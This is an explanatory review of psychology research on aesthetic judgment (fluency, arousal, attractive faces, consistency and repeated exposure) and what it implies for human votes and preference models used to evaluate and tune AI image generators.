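Belke, Leder and Carbon (2015), in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, tested whether effort changes liking for the same picture. They used five fluent portraits, by painters such as Leonardo and Manet, and five challenging ones, by painters such as Picasso, Klee and Baselitz. A separate group had found the fluent portraits more comprehensible, realistic and attractive, and the challenging ones more expressive and original, so the two sets differed in much more than ease.

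In the first experiment, 48 students rated how much they liked each portrait. Half of them then rated every portrait on 20 other scales, and the other half only looked at each one 20 times, for 2.9 seconds each time. Both groups spent about a minute on each portrait before rating their liking again. A second experiment shortened each look to half a second, and a third repeated the evaluation task with new portraits. The table gives the average liking rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, among participants with less knowledge of art.

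| Task between the two ratings | Challenging portraits, before and after | Fluent portraits, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating on 20 scales | 2.72 → 3.78 | 4.30 → 4.42 |
| Looking 20 times, 2.9 seconds each | 3.00 → 2.90 | 4.02 → 4.22 |
| Looking 20 times, 0.5 seconds each | 3.06 → 3.27 | 4.04 → 4.30 |
| Evaluating on 20 scales, new portraits | 2.48 → 3.25 | 4.43 → 4.13 |

Liking rose significantly only for the challenging portraits, and only when people evaluated them. Looking at them for the same total time without evaluating them did not have this effect, so familiarity alone cannot explain the gain. In a fourth experiment, participants evaluated one portrait by each artist and then rated a different, similar one by the same artist. Liking for the challenging portraits did not rise, which suggests that people had come to appreciate particular pictures rather than a style. Liking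 for the fluent portraits fell by almost a point, which Belke and colleagues had not expected and could not firmly explain.

In the first experiment, participants who knew more about art liked the challenging portraits more from the start, and evaluating them produced no significant gain in liking. Their liking did rise after the 2.9-second looks. Belke and colleagues suggest that these viewers interpret difficult pictures without prompting.

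The evidence is limited because each of these groups had only about 12 people. The second rating also came within the same 45-minute session, so nobody knows whether the new liking lasted. The fluent portraits stayed ahead among less knowledgeable participants, but evaluation cut their lead from 1.58 points to 0.64 in the first experiment and from 1.95 to 0.88 in the repetition. If those participants had voted, the fluent portraits would probably have won both before and after evaluation, but by a smaller margin after. Quick judgments may therefore exaggerate the lead of easy pictures more often than they produce the wrong winner. Evaluation could still reverse the result when a challenging picture's initial rating is closer to the easy one's.

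### When ease is a good sign

Liking what is easy to take in need not be a mistake. Reber and colleagues suggest that ease feels good because it usually accompanies something good, such as successful recognition or familiarity with a thing that has done no harm. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024), which revises the theory and shares an author with the original, adds that ease can be a sign of symmetry and typicality in the world.

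Ease can be evidence of skill as well as order. A painter who arranges a crowded battle so that viewers find the general at once has done something difficult. A generated picture may be hard to take in because a hand has merged with a cup or a blur hides the subject, and someone who prefers the easier picture is then choosing the better one. Ease can also be the whole purpose, as in a logo that people must recognise from a passing car.

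But a picture can also be easy to take in for reasons unrelated to its merit. The hidden outline in the 1998 experiment made a drawing seem prettier without changing the drawing. Yoo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people liked androgynous faces when they had to detect whether a face was present, but disliked the same faces when they had to classify them as male or female. Ease is therefore a useful sign of merit when it comes from how the picture was made, but it is misleading when it comes from the viewer's task or from what the viewer saw just before.

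Ease that comes from the picture itself may also keep its appeal. Reber and colleagues conjecture that people go on enjoying symmetrical patterns and clear drawings even when they know what to expect. They also cite an experiment in which people chose a poster to take home. Those who had to explain their preferences enjoyed their posters less at home than those who had chosen by gut feeling. The experiment did not compare posters that were easy to take in with harder ones, so it supports gut feeling in general, but not fluency in particular, as a guide to later enjoyment.

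How easy a picture is to take in is a weaker guide to whether informed viewers will still think well of it after examining it closely. Trained viewers tend to prefer more complex and less symmetrical designs than untrained ones do. Reber and colleagues think that training makes such designs easier to process, and that experts also consider the ideas behind a work and the norms of good taste.

### Fluency in votes on generated pictures

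No study has manipulated fluency in votes on generated pictures, so any link between the two is an inference. But the conditions of voting resemble those in which fluency matters. In *A volitional account of aesthetic experience*, McCrae (2024) objects that experimenters ask untrained people to judge pictures after a brief look, in one case two seconds per Picasso, and so may learn little about awe or absorption in a work. This is a serious criticism of research on art, but many voters judge pictures in much the same way, so the experiments may describe voting better than they describe a visit to a museum.

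The prompt could add to the effect. A voter who has just read "a castle on a hill" is much like the participants who saw a word before each picture. A castle with towers and battlements matches the words at once, while an unusual ruin may take longer to recognise as a castle. If the results of the word experiments apply here, voters will like the typical castle somewhat more for this reason, even if both pictures follow the prompt equally well.

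The evidence from generated pictures is indirect. The University of Oxford's *AI-generated food images look tastier than real ones* (2024) reports that people generally preferred AI pictures of food to real photographs, especially when they did not know which were which. The researchers suggest symmetry, shape, gloss and lighting as reasons. Symmetry fits the theory, but gloss may appeal because it makes food look fresh. People in van Hees and Varlet's study tended to prefer the AI artwork in each pair, and a separate group identified the AI work more often than chance would predict. The two kinds of picture therefore differed visibly, but the AI works were not necessarily easier to process.

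Jin and Beck (2026), in *Contributions of statistical regularity and image complexity to rapid aesthetic evaluation*, say that how easily people take in a picture depends on its complexity and on how closely it follows the regularities of the real world, for instance by showing a typical scene or an object from its usual viewpoint. Researchers could look for both influences in existing votes, but even if typical, simple pictures won more often, voters might have preferred them for other reasons. An experiment could show everyone the same two pictures, flash a matching outline before one of them for half the voters and before the other for the rest, and vary how long people must look before voting. If the outline shifted votes after two seconds but not after ten, part of the winner's advantage would come from the short look.

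## Arousal, vivid colour and attractive faces

A vivid sunset or a striking face can win a vote because it excites the viewer, whether or not it is easy to take in. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne set out the best-known theory of how excitement affects liking in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971). He held that people like moderately arousing pictures most, and find less arousing ones dull and more arousing ones unpleasant.

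### Berlyne's curve

Berlyne called a picture's power to excite a viewer its arousal potential. Part of this potential comes from physical properties, and *Examining Complexity across Domains* lists brightness, saturation and intensity as examples. The picture's meaning also contributes, since people react to a face or a snake partly by instinct and partly from experience. Berlyne gave the most weight to novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict.

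He explained the peak in liking by two systems in the brain. A reward system responds to mild arousal and makes it pleasant. An aversion system responds only to stronger arousal, but its response eventually exceeds the reward system's. Liking depends on the difference between the two responses, so it rises and then falls as arousal potential increases, forming an inverted U.

If Berlyne was right, voters should prefer the more arousing of two dull pictures but the calmer of two garish ones. They would then turn against a generator whose pictures had become too vivid. If liking simply rises with arousal, they would keep rewarding more vividness.

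### Tests of the curve

Later research supports the link between complexity and arousal better than it supports the peak. Marin, Lampatz and colleagues (2016), in *Berlyne Revisited*, tested both with 96 photographs of everyday scenes, cartoon versions of the same photographs, and 96 paintings. The 206 participants, all women, saw each picture for five seconds. They rated how complex, arousing and familiar it was, and one of three things: how beautiful it was, how pleasant it was, or how much they liked it.

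Participants found complex pictures more arousing in every condition, most clearly for paintings. But their ratings did not peak at moderate complexity. For photographs and cartoons, complexity had no significant relation to beauty, pleasantness or liking. For paintings, the result depended on the wording of the question. With familiarity held constant, participants found complex paintings somewhat more beautiful (a correlation of 0.26) and slightly less pleasant (−0.16), and complexity had no relation to liking.

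Some of the peaks in liking that researchers find come from averaging people with different tastes. Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016), in *Liking versus Complexity*, showed 30 people 144 computer-made grey patterns for one second each. Average liking peaked at middling complexity, but that peak described neither of the two groups the researchers found when they used a clustering program to group people with similar ratings. One group of 20 people liked simple patterns best (a correlation of −0.79 between complexity and liking), and the other 10 people liked complex ones best (0.87).

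Spehar and Wilde (2026) found half of the curve in *Individual Differences in Perceived Complexity, Visual Discomfort, and Preference for Images*, in which 89 students rated artificial patterns with four levels of fine detail. Students liked the most detailed patterns least and found them the most uncomfortable. Liking rose as detail fell to a middling level, then levelled off instead of falling for the simplest patterns, perhaps because even those were not simple enough to be boring.

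The theory is also hard to refute because, according to *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings*, it cannot predict where the peak will lie. If liking only rises with complexity in an experiment, a defender can say that none of the pictures was complex enough to reach the peak. Marin and colleagues still think that arousal matters, because many studies have linked it to preference. That is reasonable, but it gives little reason to expect voters to reject pictures that are too vivid.

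### Colour and detail in winning pictures

The vote collections described earlier do not record how aroused the voters were, but researchers can check whether winning pictures have more of the properties that Berlyne thought arousing. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 pairs each from HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic and had GPT-4 score each picture's brightness, composition and colour. They took higher scores to mean brighter light, more complex and detailed compositions, and more vivid colours.

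| Property | HPD v2: winners | HPD v2: losers | Pick-a-Pic: winners | Pick-a-Pic: losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 40.6 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Composition | 45.2 | 41.6 | 46.1 | 45.9 |
| Colour | 42.3 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

In HPD v2, the winning images were more vivid and complex than the losing ones, but in Pick-a-Pic there was almost no difference, so these data do not show that voters generally prefer vivid colour. The instructions may partly explain the difference between the datasets, since HPD v2's contractors ranked pictures by aesthetic appeal, while Pick-a-Pic's users chose what they personally preferred. Marin and colleagues found that complexity correlated with how beautiful people found paintings, but not with how much they liked them.

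The choice of generators may also matter. HPD v2 compares some weak generators with much better ones. If the better ones also make more colourful and detailed pictures, colour will be associated with winning even if voters ignore it. Another weakness is that the scores are an AI model's impressions, whereas a researcher could calculate saturation and contrast directly from the pixels.

The preference models trained on these collections differ in a similar way. Yuan and colleagues used them to tune BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, two inpainting generators, which fill in a missing part of a picture. For each gap, the generator made 16 versions, a preference model picked the best and the worst, and the generator was trained on that pair. BrushNet produced much more vivid pictures after tuning with HPSv2, the preference model trained on HPD v2, than after tuning with PickScore. GPT-4 scored the HPSv2-tuned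 version 81.3 for colour and 83.0 for composition, and the PickScore-tuned version 70.6 and 75.0. With FLUX.1 Fill, the differences were only about one point.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that PickScore favours dim light, muted colours and simple compositions. Their figures better support the weaker claim that it favours vividness less than HPSv2 does. The colour comparison omits the untuned generators, so it can't show whether tuning on PickScore made their pictures duller. The winning images in Pick-a-Pic were also hardly duller than the losing ones, which suggests that a model trained on those choices would be indifferent to vividness.

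Extra vividness helped FLUX.1 Fill more than BrushNet. GPT-4 also graded the pictures' overall quality out of 100. BrushNet's pictures were vibrant from the start, and its grade rose from 79.4 to 82.7 with PickScore but only to 79.9 with HPSv2. FLUX.1 Fill made plainer pictures, and its grade rose from 83.9 to 84.7 with HPSv2 and to 84.2 with PickScore. This fits Berlyne's curve, since more vividness helps a plain picture and can spoil a vivid one. But the two preference models' grades for FLUX.1 Fill differ by only half a point, and they came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

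Other reports about colour rely on researchers' impressions of sample pictures. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning with HPSv2 made pictures over-saturated, while tuning with another preference model, UnifiedReward, made them unnaturally dark. Ban and colleagues saw a drift towards "generic embellishment" when they tuned on Arena's preference score alone. They had tried to make that score depend less on colour by randomly changing the brightness, contrast and saturation of pictures while training the preference model. This precaution is evidence that they saw a risk, but it does not measure how strongly Arena's voters favour vivid pictures.

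Some preference models reward detail by design. The model in *VisionReward* (2024) scores a picture from answers to a checklist, which includes whether the image is "very rich", whether its details are "very exquisite" and whether a human face in it is "very beautiful".

### Ranking real and generated faces

Mannering and colleagues tested whether people rank attractive faces higher even when they are not asked to judge beauty. Each of the 47 participants ranked 20 sets of faces. They believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. After ranking the faces by either fidelity or aesthetic preference, participants rated each one from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

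The main analysis used only the real photographs, two in each set, which Mannering and colleagues assumed were of similar quality because they contained no generation errors. For each set, they subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged the differences for each participant. The tendency to rank attractive faces higher was significant under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference) and stronger under the aesthetic one.

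Faces that participants considered trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence for this was weaker. Faces they considered familiar did not rank significantly higher. This counts against familiarity as the reason attractive faces ranked higher, although a study of 47 people could easily miss a small effect. Fluency could still be the reason, because a typical face can be easy to process without reminding the viewer of anyone.

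Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so ranking a face highly may have led them to rate it as more attractive. Flattering light or a good camera angle could also make both the photograph and the face look better. Mannering and colleagues checked that none of the real photographs was labelled as blurred in the collection, but sharp photographs can still differ in quality.

An earlier experiment that they cite supports the same conclusion. Participants briefly saw real faces and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They more often judged attractive faces to be real, so attractiveness can influence a judgment that is nominally about realism.

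### A simulated leaderboard

To estimate how much this could affect a ranking, Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate contests between a team of real faces and a team of generated ones. Both teams started at 1,500 Elo points, and the researchers ran the contests 10,000 times in random order. They chose the faces so that the generated team was more attractive in one version and the real team was more attractive in the other.

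| Faces selected | Mean attractiveness, real and generated | Final Elo points, real and generated |
|---|---|---|
| Generated faces more attractive | 34.1 and 67.9 | 1,438 and 1,562 |
| Real faces more attractive | 63.5 and 53.7 | 1,506 and 1,494 |

The attractive generated faces led by about 124 points, a win rate of roughly 67%. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, a win rate of about 52%. The two versions were not symmetric, however, because the gap in attractiveness was 34 points in one and 10 in the other.

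Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as a sign that leaderboards are vulnerable, not as a measurement of error in any existing one. They selected the faces using ratings from the same people whose choices they then counted, which probably made the lead larger. Real leaderboards also include many pictures without faces. If one vote in ten compared faces, and one generator won 67% of those votes and half of the rest, it would win 51.7% of all votes and lead by about 12 points. That lead is small, but larger than the four points that separate the two best generators for art.

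### Attractive faces and preference models

If voters favour attractive faces, a model trained on their votes could learn to do the same. Mannering and colleagues tested this with editing software that can strengthen or weaken one facial attribute at a time. They took 100 portraits and made four edits for each of 40 attributes, such as a pointy nose or rosy cheeks. One attribute was "attractive", a label from the CelebA-HQ collection. They measured how closely each model's score followed the strength of each edit.

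Five of the models were trained on human preference data. The other two were controls: CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which scores pictures for beauty.

| Model | Attribute most closely related to the score | Correlation of the score with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
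| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | Blond hair (0.37) | Not among the five strongest |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Not among the five strongest |

The comparison between CLIP and PickScore is the most informative, because PickScore is CLIP with further training on votes. Attractiveness is the strongest correlate of PickScore's output but is not among CLIP's top five, so the training on votes probably introduced the pattern. LAION-Aesthetics is a less clean control because it also learned from human taste. Mannering and colleagues class it as a model without preference data, but its developers trained it on people's ratings of single pictures.

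ImageReward showed the weakest pattern of the five preference models. When Mannering and colleagues replaced the general caption "a photo of a face" with a detailed one for each picture, ImageReward's scores were no longer linked with attractiveness, while the other four models' scores still were. The researchers suggest this is because the instructions to ImageReward's annotators gave little weight to personal liking. Having to rate each picture before ranking it may also have slowed the annotators down. ImageReward also differs from the other models in its design and training pictures, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

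The editing software may have changed more than the intended attribute, so Mannering and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in score. This is much less than the edited faces suggest, as expected, because unedited photographs differ in many other ways.

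In one example, Stable Diffusion v1.5 was prompted for an attractive face and produced one with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. All four preference models tested still scored it above an "unattractive" face by GPT-Image-2, a generator four years newer. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens. Tuning generators on these models can therefore make the faces in their pictures more attractive. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimizing for PickScore also increased bare skin more than optimizing for other models did.

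### Reducing the effect of attractiveness

Changing the instruction removes only a small part of the effect. In the simulation by Mannering and colleagues, the attractive generated faces led by 131 points (a 68% win rate) when participants ranked by aesthetic preference and by 117 points (66%) when they ranked by fidelity. The researchers also propose testing time limits and separate ratings for different qualities.

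Their other remedy corrects the preference model's score after training. If *S* is the original score and *A* the predicted attractiveness of the face, the adjusted score is

$$\hat S=S+\beta_0A+\beta_1$$

A program chooses the two numbers β₀ and β₁ to make the following quantity small:

$$\lVert S-\hat S\rVert^2+\lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

The left-hand term keeps the adjusted scores close to the originals. In the other term, *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one could learn about a face's attractiveness from its adjusted score. It is zero when the two are unrelated. λ sets the weight on removing that relation.

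Mannering and colleagues tried this with four preference models and 10,000 pictures from each of five generators, using 1,000 pictures to set the correction and 9,000 to test it. Before the correction, the correlations between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. Afterwards, none was above 0.11. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

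The correction takes little compute, but it relies on another network to estimate who is attractive. That network's output matched the labels in a large collection of celebrity photographs 81% of the time, and the adjusted scores inherit its biases. A lower correlation also does not prove that selecting by the adjusted scores yields better pictures. To show that, researchers would have to compare the scores with human judgments of quality that were not influenced by attractiveness.

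### Whether the attraction fades

The study by Mannering and colleagues shows that people's choices reflect both the attractiveness of a face and the quality of the picture. It does not show that the attraction is a passing reaction, because participants ranked each set only once and nobody measured their arousal. Those who took longer over the survey tended to favour attractive faces less, as they would if the reaction weakened with time. But this trend was not significant, and slower participants may have been more careful.

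Attraction to a face may also last, in which case the same person would vote for the picture again a month later. The vote would be stable but still a poor measure of how well the generator had made the picture.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the vote is for. A Pick-a-Pic user who preferred the more attractive face was right to choose it. Mannering and colleagues want attractiveness to affect the score only when the prompt calls for it. It would then count for a prompt requesting a glamorous film star, but not for one requesting a weather-beaten fisherman, where a handsome young face would be a mistake.

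## Whether people agree with their own earlier judgments

Someone who prefers one of two images today may prefer the other next month. Researchers usually measure this with the test–retest correlation, which is 1 if the first and second ratings rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 if the first ratings don't help predict the second.

The correlation is unaffected by any general rise or fall in liking. A person who rates three pictures 3, 5 and 7, and a month later rates them 1, 3 and 5, has a correlation of 1 despite now liking every picture less. This hardly matters for votes, since a vote records only which picture the person prefers. The correlation also depends on the choice of pictures, which is a bigger problem. If some are splendid and others ugly, people will put them in nearly the same order each time, even if their ratings vary.

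People could also seem consistent because they remember their earlier answers. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, describe evidence against this explanation. People with Alzheimer's disease remembered the pictures much worse than healthy people of the same age, but for most kinds of picture their preferences were not significantly less stable.

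### How steady one person's judgments are

Vessel and Rubin (2010) used a method close to picture voting. According to Chamberlain (2022) in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, participants chose between pairs of pictures, and the researchers estimated how much each person liked each picture. They then compared the estimates from the first half of the session with those from the second.

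In *Using Ratings and Response Latencies to Evaluate the Consistency*, Tractinsky, Cokhavi and Kirschenbaum (2004) had 40 students rate the attractiveness of 50 web pages twice, first after seeing each page for half a second and then after ten seconds. Tractinsky and Klimov (2022) give the results for individual students in *Beautiful secrets*, a proposal to replace passwords with people's taste in pictures.

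In *XPASS-Vis*, Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) had people rate about 650 artworks, fashion photographs and landscape videos at their own pace over two weeks. Twelve items of each kind appeared twice. The table also includes two older experiments that Pugach and colleagues review, one by Hönekopp on faces and one by McManus and colleagues on geometric shapes.

| Experiment | What people judged | Time between judgments | Correlation with their own earlier judgments |
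|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel and Rubin | Pairs of abstract images or real-world scenes | Two halves of one session | Mean 0.67 for abstract images, 0.71 for scenes |
| Tractinsky and colleagues | Web pages, rated from 1 to 10 | Two phases of one experiment | Median 0.60, range −0.09 to 0.90 |
| Hönekopp | Faces, rated for attractiveness | One week | 0.74 |
| Hayashi and colleagues | Art, fashion and landscape videos, rated from 1 to 7 | Up to two weeks | 0.57 for art, 0.58 for fashion, 0.59 for landscapes |
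| McManus and colleagues | Geometric shapes | About five months | About 0.6 to 0.7 |

The web-page students varied widely, from one who gave nearly the same order twice to one whose first ratings did not predict the second. Some of the changes may be due to the longer second look, which let students see more detail. In the study by Hayashi and colleagues, 129 participants changed their ratings by 0.7 to 0.8 of a point on average. The researchers had already removed 16 of the original 145 for inconsistent, nearly constant or very fast answers, so an unfiltered crowd would probably have been less consistent.

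The correlations don't clearly fall as the interval between judgments grows. People disagreed with themselves even within one session, and McManus's nine participants were about as consistent after five months. This suggests much of the disagreement is momentary inconsistency rather than a gradual change of taste, but the comparison is rough because the experiments differ in their pictures, participants and methods.

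Pugach and colleagues used rankings instead of ratings. They gave 76 people four sets of eight printed pictures: painted landscapes, photographs of landscapes, painted portraits and photographs of faces. Participants ranked each set from least to most favourite and did so again two weeks later. The researchers counted how many places each picture had moved.

| Age group | People | Average change in places |
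|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 13 | 2.06 |
| 7–9 | 9 | 1.20 |
| 11–16 | 11 | 1.32 |
| 20–22 | 16 | 1.07 |
| 30 and over | 12 | 1.21 |
| Elderly (average age 74) | 15 | 1.69 |

Two random rankings would differ by 2.63 places on average, so every group did better than chance. But even the most consistent group, the undergraduates, moved each picture by about one place. A move of that size can reverse a vote between two neighbours in the ranking, but not between the favourite and the least favourite.

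Pugach and colleagues also report an average rank correlation of only 0.27. This is hard to reconcile with the rank changes they report, which average 1.44 places over all participants, little more than half of what chance would produce. The rank changes are safer to rely on. Tractinsky and Klimov object that the sets were small and the pictures in each too similar, which makes people seem less consistent than they are. The objection is fair for taste in general, but comparisons between two leading image generators also involve similar pictures.

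Votes on text provide a more direct comparison. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The study is small, but its results fit the expectation that people are less likely to repeat close choices.

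A repeat rate of 68% sounds worse than it is. Suppose that a voter has a steady leaning and votes in line with it with probability *q* on each occasion. Two votes agree if both follow the leaning or both go against it, so the chance of agreement is

$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

This equals 0.68 when *q* is 0.8, so if everyone were equally consistent, each vote would match the voter's leaning four times in five. The calculation ignores ties and assumes that people don't remember their first choice.

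### Why a crowd is steadier than its members

The students who rated web pages were much more consistent as a group than as individuals. When Tractinsky and colleagues averaged all 40 ratings of each page, the averages from the two phases correlated at 0.92, compared with a median of 0.60 for individual students. One student may rate a page higher the second time while another rates it lower for unrelated reasons, and these changes cancel out in the average.

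The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, divide the variation in people's ratings into three parts: taste that people share, taste that is private but repeatable, and a remainder that does not repeat. Call these shares *s*, *p* and *e*, so that they add up to 1. One person's test–retest correlation is then *s* + *p*. If the same *n* people rate the pictures twice, their averages correlate at

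$$r_n=\frac{s+p/n}{s+p/n+e/n}$$

With *s* = 0.2, *p* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.4, the correlation is 0.60 for one person and 0.95 for the averages of 40 people. These shares are illustrative, but they give results close to those for the web pages. Averaging shrinks private taste along with the noise, so a steady average doesn't prove that individuals are steady or that they share the taste it describes.

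A picture's share of the vote can be stable even when many voters change their choices. Suppose that each of 1,000 people has a 60% chance of picking picture A over picture B every time they vote. In a second vote, only about 52% of them will repeat their choice, but A's share will usually stay between 57% and 63%, so its Bradley–Terry score will hardly move. If instead 600 people always picked A and 400 always picked B, A's share would also be 60%, but everyone would repeat their choice. Researchers need a second vote from the same people to tell these two groups apart.

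Noise also averages out within one person's judgments. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) examines 553 people who each rated at least 100 artworks. It measures each person's leaning towards abstract art by subtracting their ratings of figurative works from their ratings of abstract ones. Leanings calculated from one half of the artworks correlated at 0.96 with those from the other half. Someone's broad taste can therefore be clear even when their rating of any single picture is unreliable. The analysis split the ratings by artwork, not by date, so it doesn't show that the leaning would last for years.

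### Change that more votes cannot remove

Averaging reduces noise because noise pushes different people in different directions, but it doesn't remove a systematic change, which pushes many people the same way. Suppose 60% of voters choose A today, but some of them tire of it and only 50% would choose it next month. The margin of error for today's share is about 10 percentage points with 100 votes and about 1 with 10,000, but the extra votes don't help predict next month's share. Similarly, using 9 to 19 judges per pair in *HPSv3* makes the result less dependent on any one judge's momentary lapse, but doesn't show whether the judges' preferences would change over time.

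Researchers can separate noise from systematic change by asking the same people to vote again and counting the reversals in each direction. In the undecided crowd, about 24% of voters would switch from A to B and another 24% from B to A. If 30% switched to B and 15% to A, the crowd's preference would have shifted toward B.

A winner's lead can also shrink without any change of taste. Suppose ten people vote between two pictures they like equally. About three times in four, one picture will win by luck with at least six votes, but in a new vote it will get five on average. Researchers who retest only the winners of small votes will therefore see those leads shrink. A shrinking lead is evidence of a passing reaction only when it shrinks by more than chance alone would explain.

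Ratings from two occasions can be highly correlated even when they change systematically. In Kattner and Gast's *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, average ratings of paintings correlated at 0.92 across two occasions, although people liked the paintings more overall the second time. Isik and Vessel, by contrast, found no significant change in the average rating when 50 people rated clips of dance and landscapes twice, about 15 minutes apart.

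The way researchers collect judgments can also cause systematic differences. *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (2023) compares scores for the same photographs in two collections, AVA and EVA. AVA's scores come from photography contests, and EVA's come from an online experiment with explicit rating scales. The two sets of scores correlate at only 0.49. Small numbers of raters may explain part of the disagreement. Adding raters would reduce that part but would not remove any difference caused by the procedure.

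### A glance and a longer look

A vote may depend on how long people look, if first impressions change in a predictable direction within seconds. Schulz and Hayn-Leichsenring (2017), in *Face Attractiveness versus Artistic Beauty in Art Portraits*, showed people 100 painted portraits for a twentieth of a second each, and later for three seconds each. One group of 20 rated how attractive the sitters were, and another group of 20 rated the portraits' artistic beauty. Ratings after short and long viewing correlated at 0.92 for attractiveness but only 0.57 for artistic beauty.

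The correlations probably show whether participants who gave generous ratings after a glance were also generous after a longer look, not whether the same portraits got the higher ratings both times. Schulz and Hayn-Leichsenring describe them as correlations between participants' mean ratings, and the p-value of 0.006 for artistic beauty fits about 20 data points, one per participant. With the 100 portraits as data points, it would be far smaller. The correlations therefore probably don't show that people see at once which sitter is attractive but need longer to see which portrait is beautiful.

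The average ratings are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, attractiveness fell from 0.456 after the glance to 0.432 after the longer look, while artistic beauty rose from 0.429 to 0.460. Neither change is conclusive by itself, because the rise was not significant and the test statistic for the fall gives a p-value of about 0.08 on the usual two-sided test, not the reported 0.048. But the difference between the two changes was significant (p = 0.026). Ratings also fell for photographs of faces, from 0.491 to 0.443, and of landscapes, from 0.538 to 0.500.

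A very short look may therefore make a face seem more attractive, although the longer look always came second, when people had already seen every picture. The effect on voting is probably small, because Papadopoulos and colleagues' participants looked at each picture for about 2.2 seconds in total before choosing, which is much closer to the longer look than to the very short one.

### Posters chosen with and without reasons

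What people think about while choosing can also shift their choices in one direction. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) tested this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, using posters that people took home. Reber and colleagues cite this experiment in support of gut feeling. The 43 participants, all women students, saw five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break".

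Before rating the posters, 22 of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other 21 wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then chose a poster while the experimenter was out of the room. Twenty of the 21 controls (95%) chose an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 women who had given reasons (64%).

A different experimenter telephoned the women an average of 25 days later (much later for the first eight participants) and reached 40 of them. The experimenter asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would accept for it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, averaging −0.26 on a combined standardised scale, compared with 0.26 for the controls (p = 0.02).

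Wilson and colleagues think that people wrote down what was easiest to put into words and then adopted the opinion that their reasons implied. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but nearly equal numbers for the art posters. Weeks later, the reasons had faded from memory and the women's usual taste returned. This fits the finding that, before taking their chosen poster home, women who gave reasons had rated it as highly as the controls rated theirs.

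The experiment provides stronger evidence that giving reasons reduced satisfaction than that it did so by leading women to choose the wrong poster. If the wrong choice caused the regret, women who gave reasons but still chose art should have been as satisfied as the controls. They were less satisfied (−0.10 compared with 0.23), though these subgroups are small and depended on which poster each woman chose. Only one control took a humorous poster, so Wilson and colleagues could not properly test whether the type of poster mattered. The loss of satisfaction also occurred mainly among women who had taken few art courses.

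Giving reasons seems to have made people less favorable to the paintings here, whereas in Belke and colleagues' experiments evaluation raised people's liking for challenging portraits. A difference between the tasks could explain this. Belke's participants answered 20 prepared questions about each portrait, which may have drawn their attention to merits they would have missed, while Wilson's had to find their own words. Visitors to Arena do neither before they vote, so they are most like Wilson's controls. ImageRewardDB's annotators had to rate each picture on set criteria before ranking it, which is closer to Belke's task.

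## What repeated viewing does to liking

The women in Wilson and colleagues' experiment could look at their posters for weeks, and someone who uses a generated picture as phone wallpaper sees it many times a day. People usually vote on a pair of pictures after a first look. Their vote remains a good guide to which picture they would prefer after many viewings only if their liking for the winner lasts about as well as their liking for the loser.

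### The mere exposure effect

In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that merely encountering things repeatedly makes people like them more. His examples included nonsense syllables, Chinese characters and faces. In the typical experiment that Gordon and Holyoak (1983) describe, people see a series of items, some more often than others, and then rate how much they like each one. They generally give higher ratings to the items they saw more often.

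Repeated viewing can increase liking even when people don't remember the earlier encounters. *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect* (Bornstein and D'Agostino, 1992) reports that the effect is substantially larger for items people perceived without being aware of them. Fluency theory can explain this, because an earlier encounter makes an item easier to take in, but people may discount that ease once they know where it comes from, as Jakesch and Carbon (2012) point out in *The Mere Exposure Effect in the Domain of Haptics*. If so, a picture that someone has half noticed in advertisements should gain more from repetition than one they chose and hung on the wall.

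### The rise and the fall

Berlyne explained the effect of repetition by two opposing processes. As a picture becomes familiar, it stops being strange and people like it more, but they also grow bored with it. On this two-factor account, liking rises at first and falls once boredom outweighs the gain from familiarity. People learn a simple picture quickly, so their liking for it should peak sooner than for a complex one. Jakesch and Carbon also describe a later version by Bornstein and D'Agostino, which covers only the rise. In this version, repetition makes a picture easier to take in, and the resulting feeling of familiarity raises liking.

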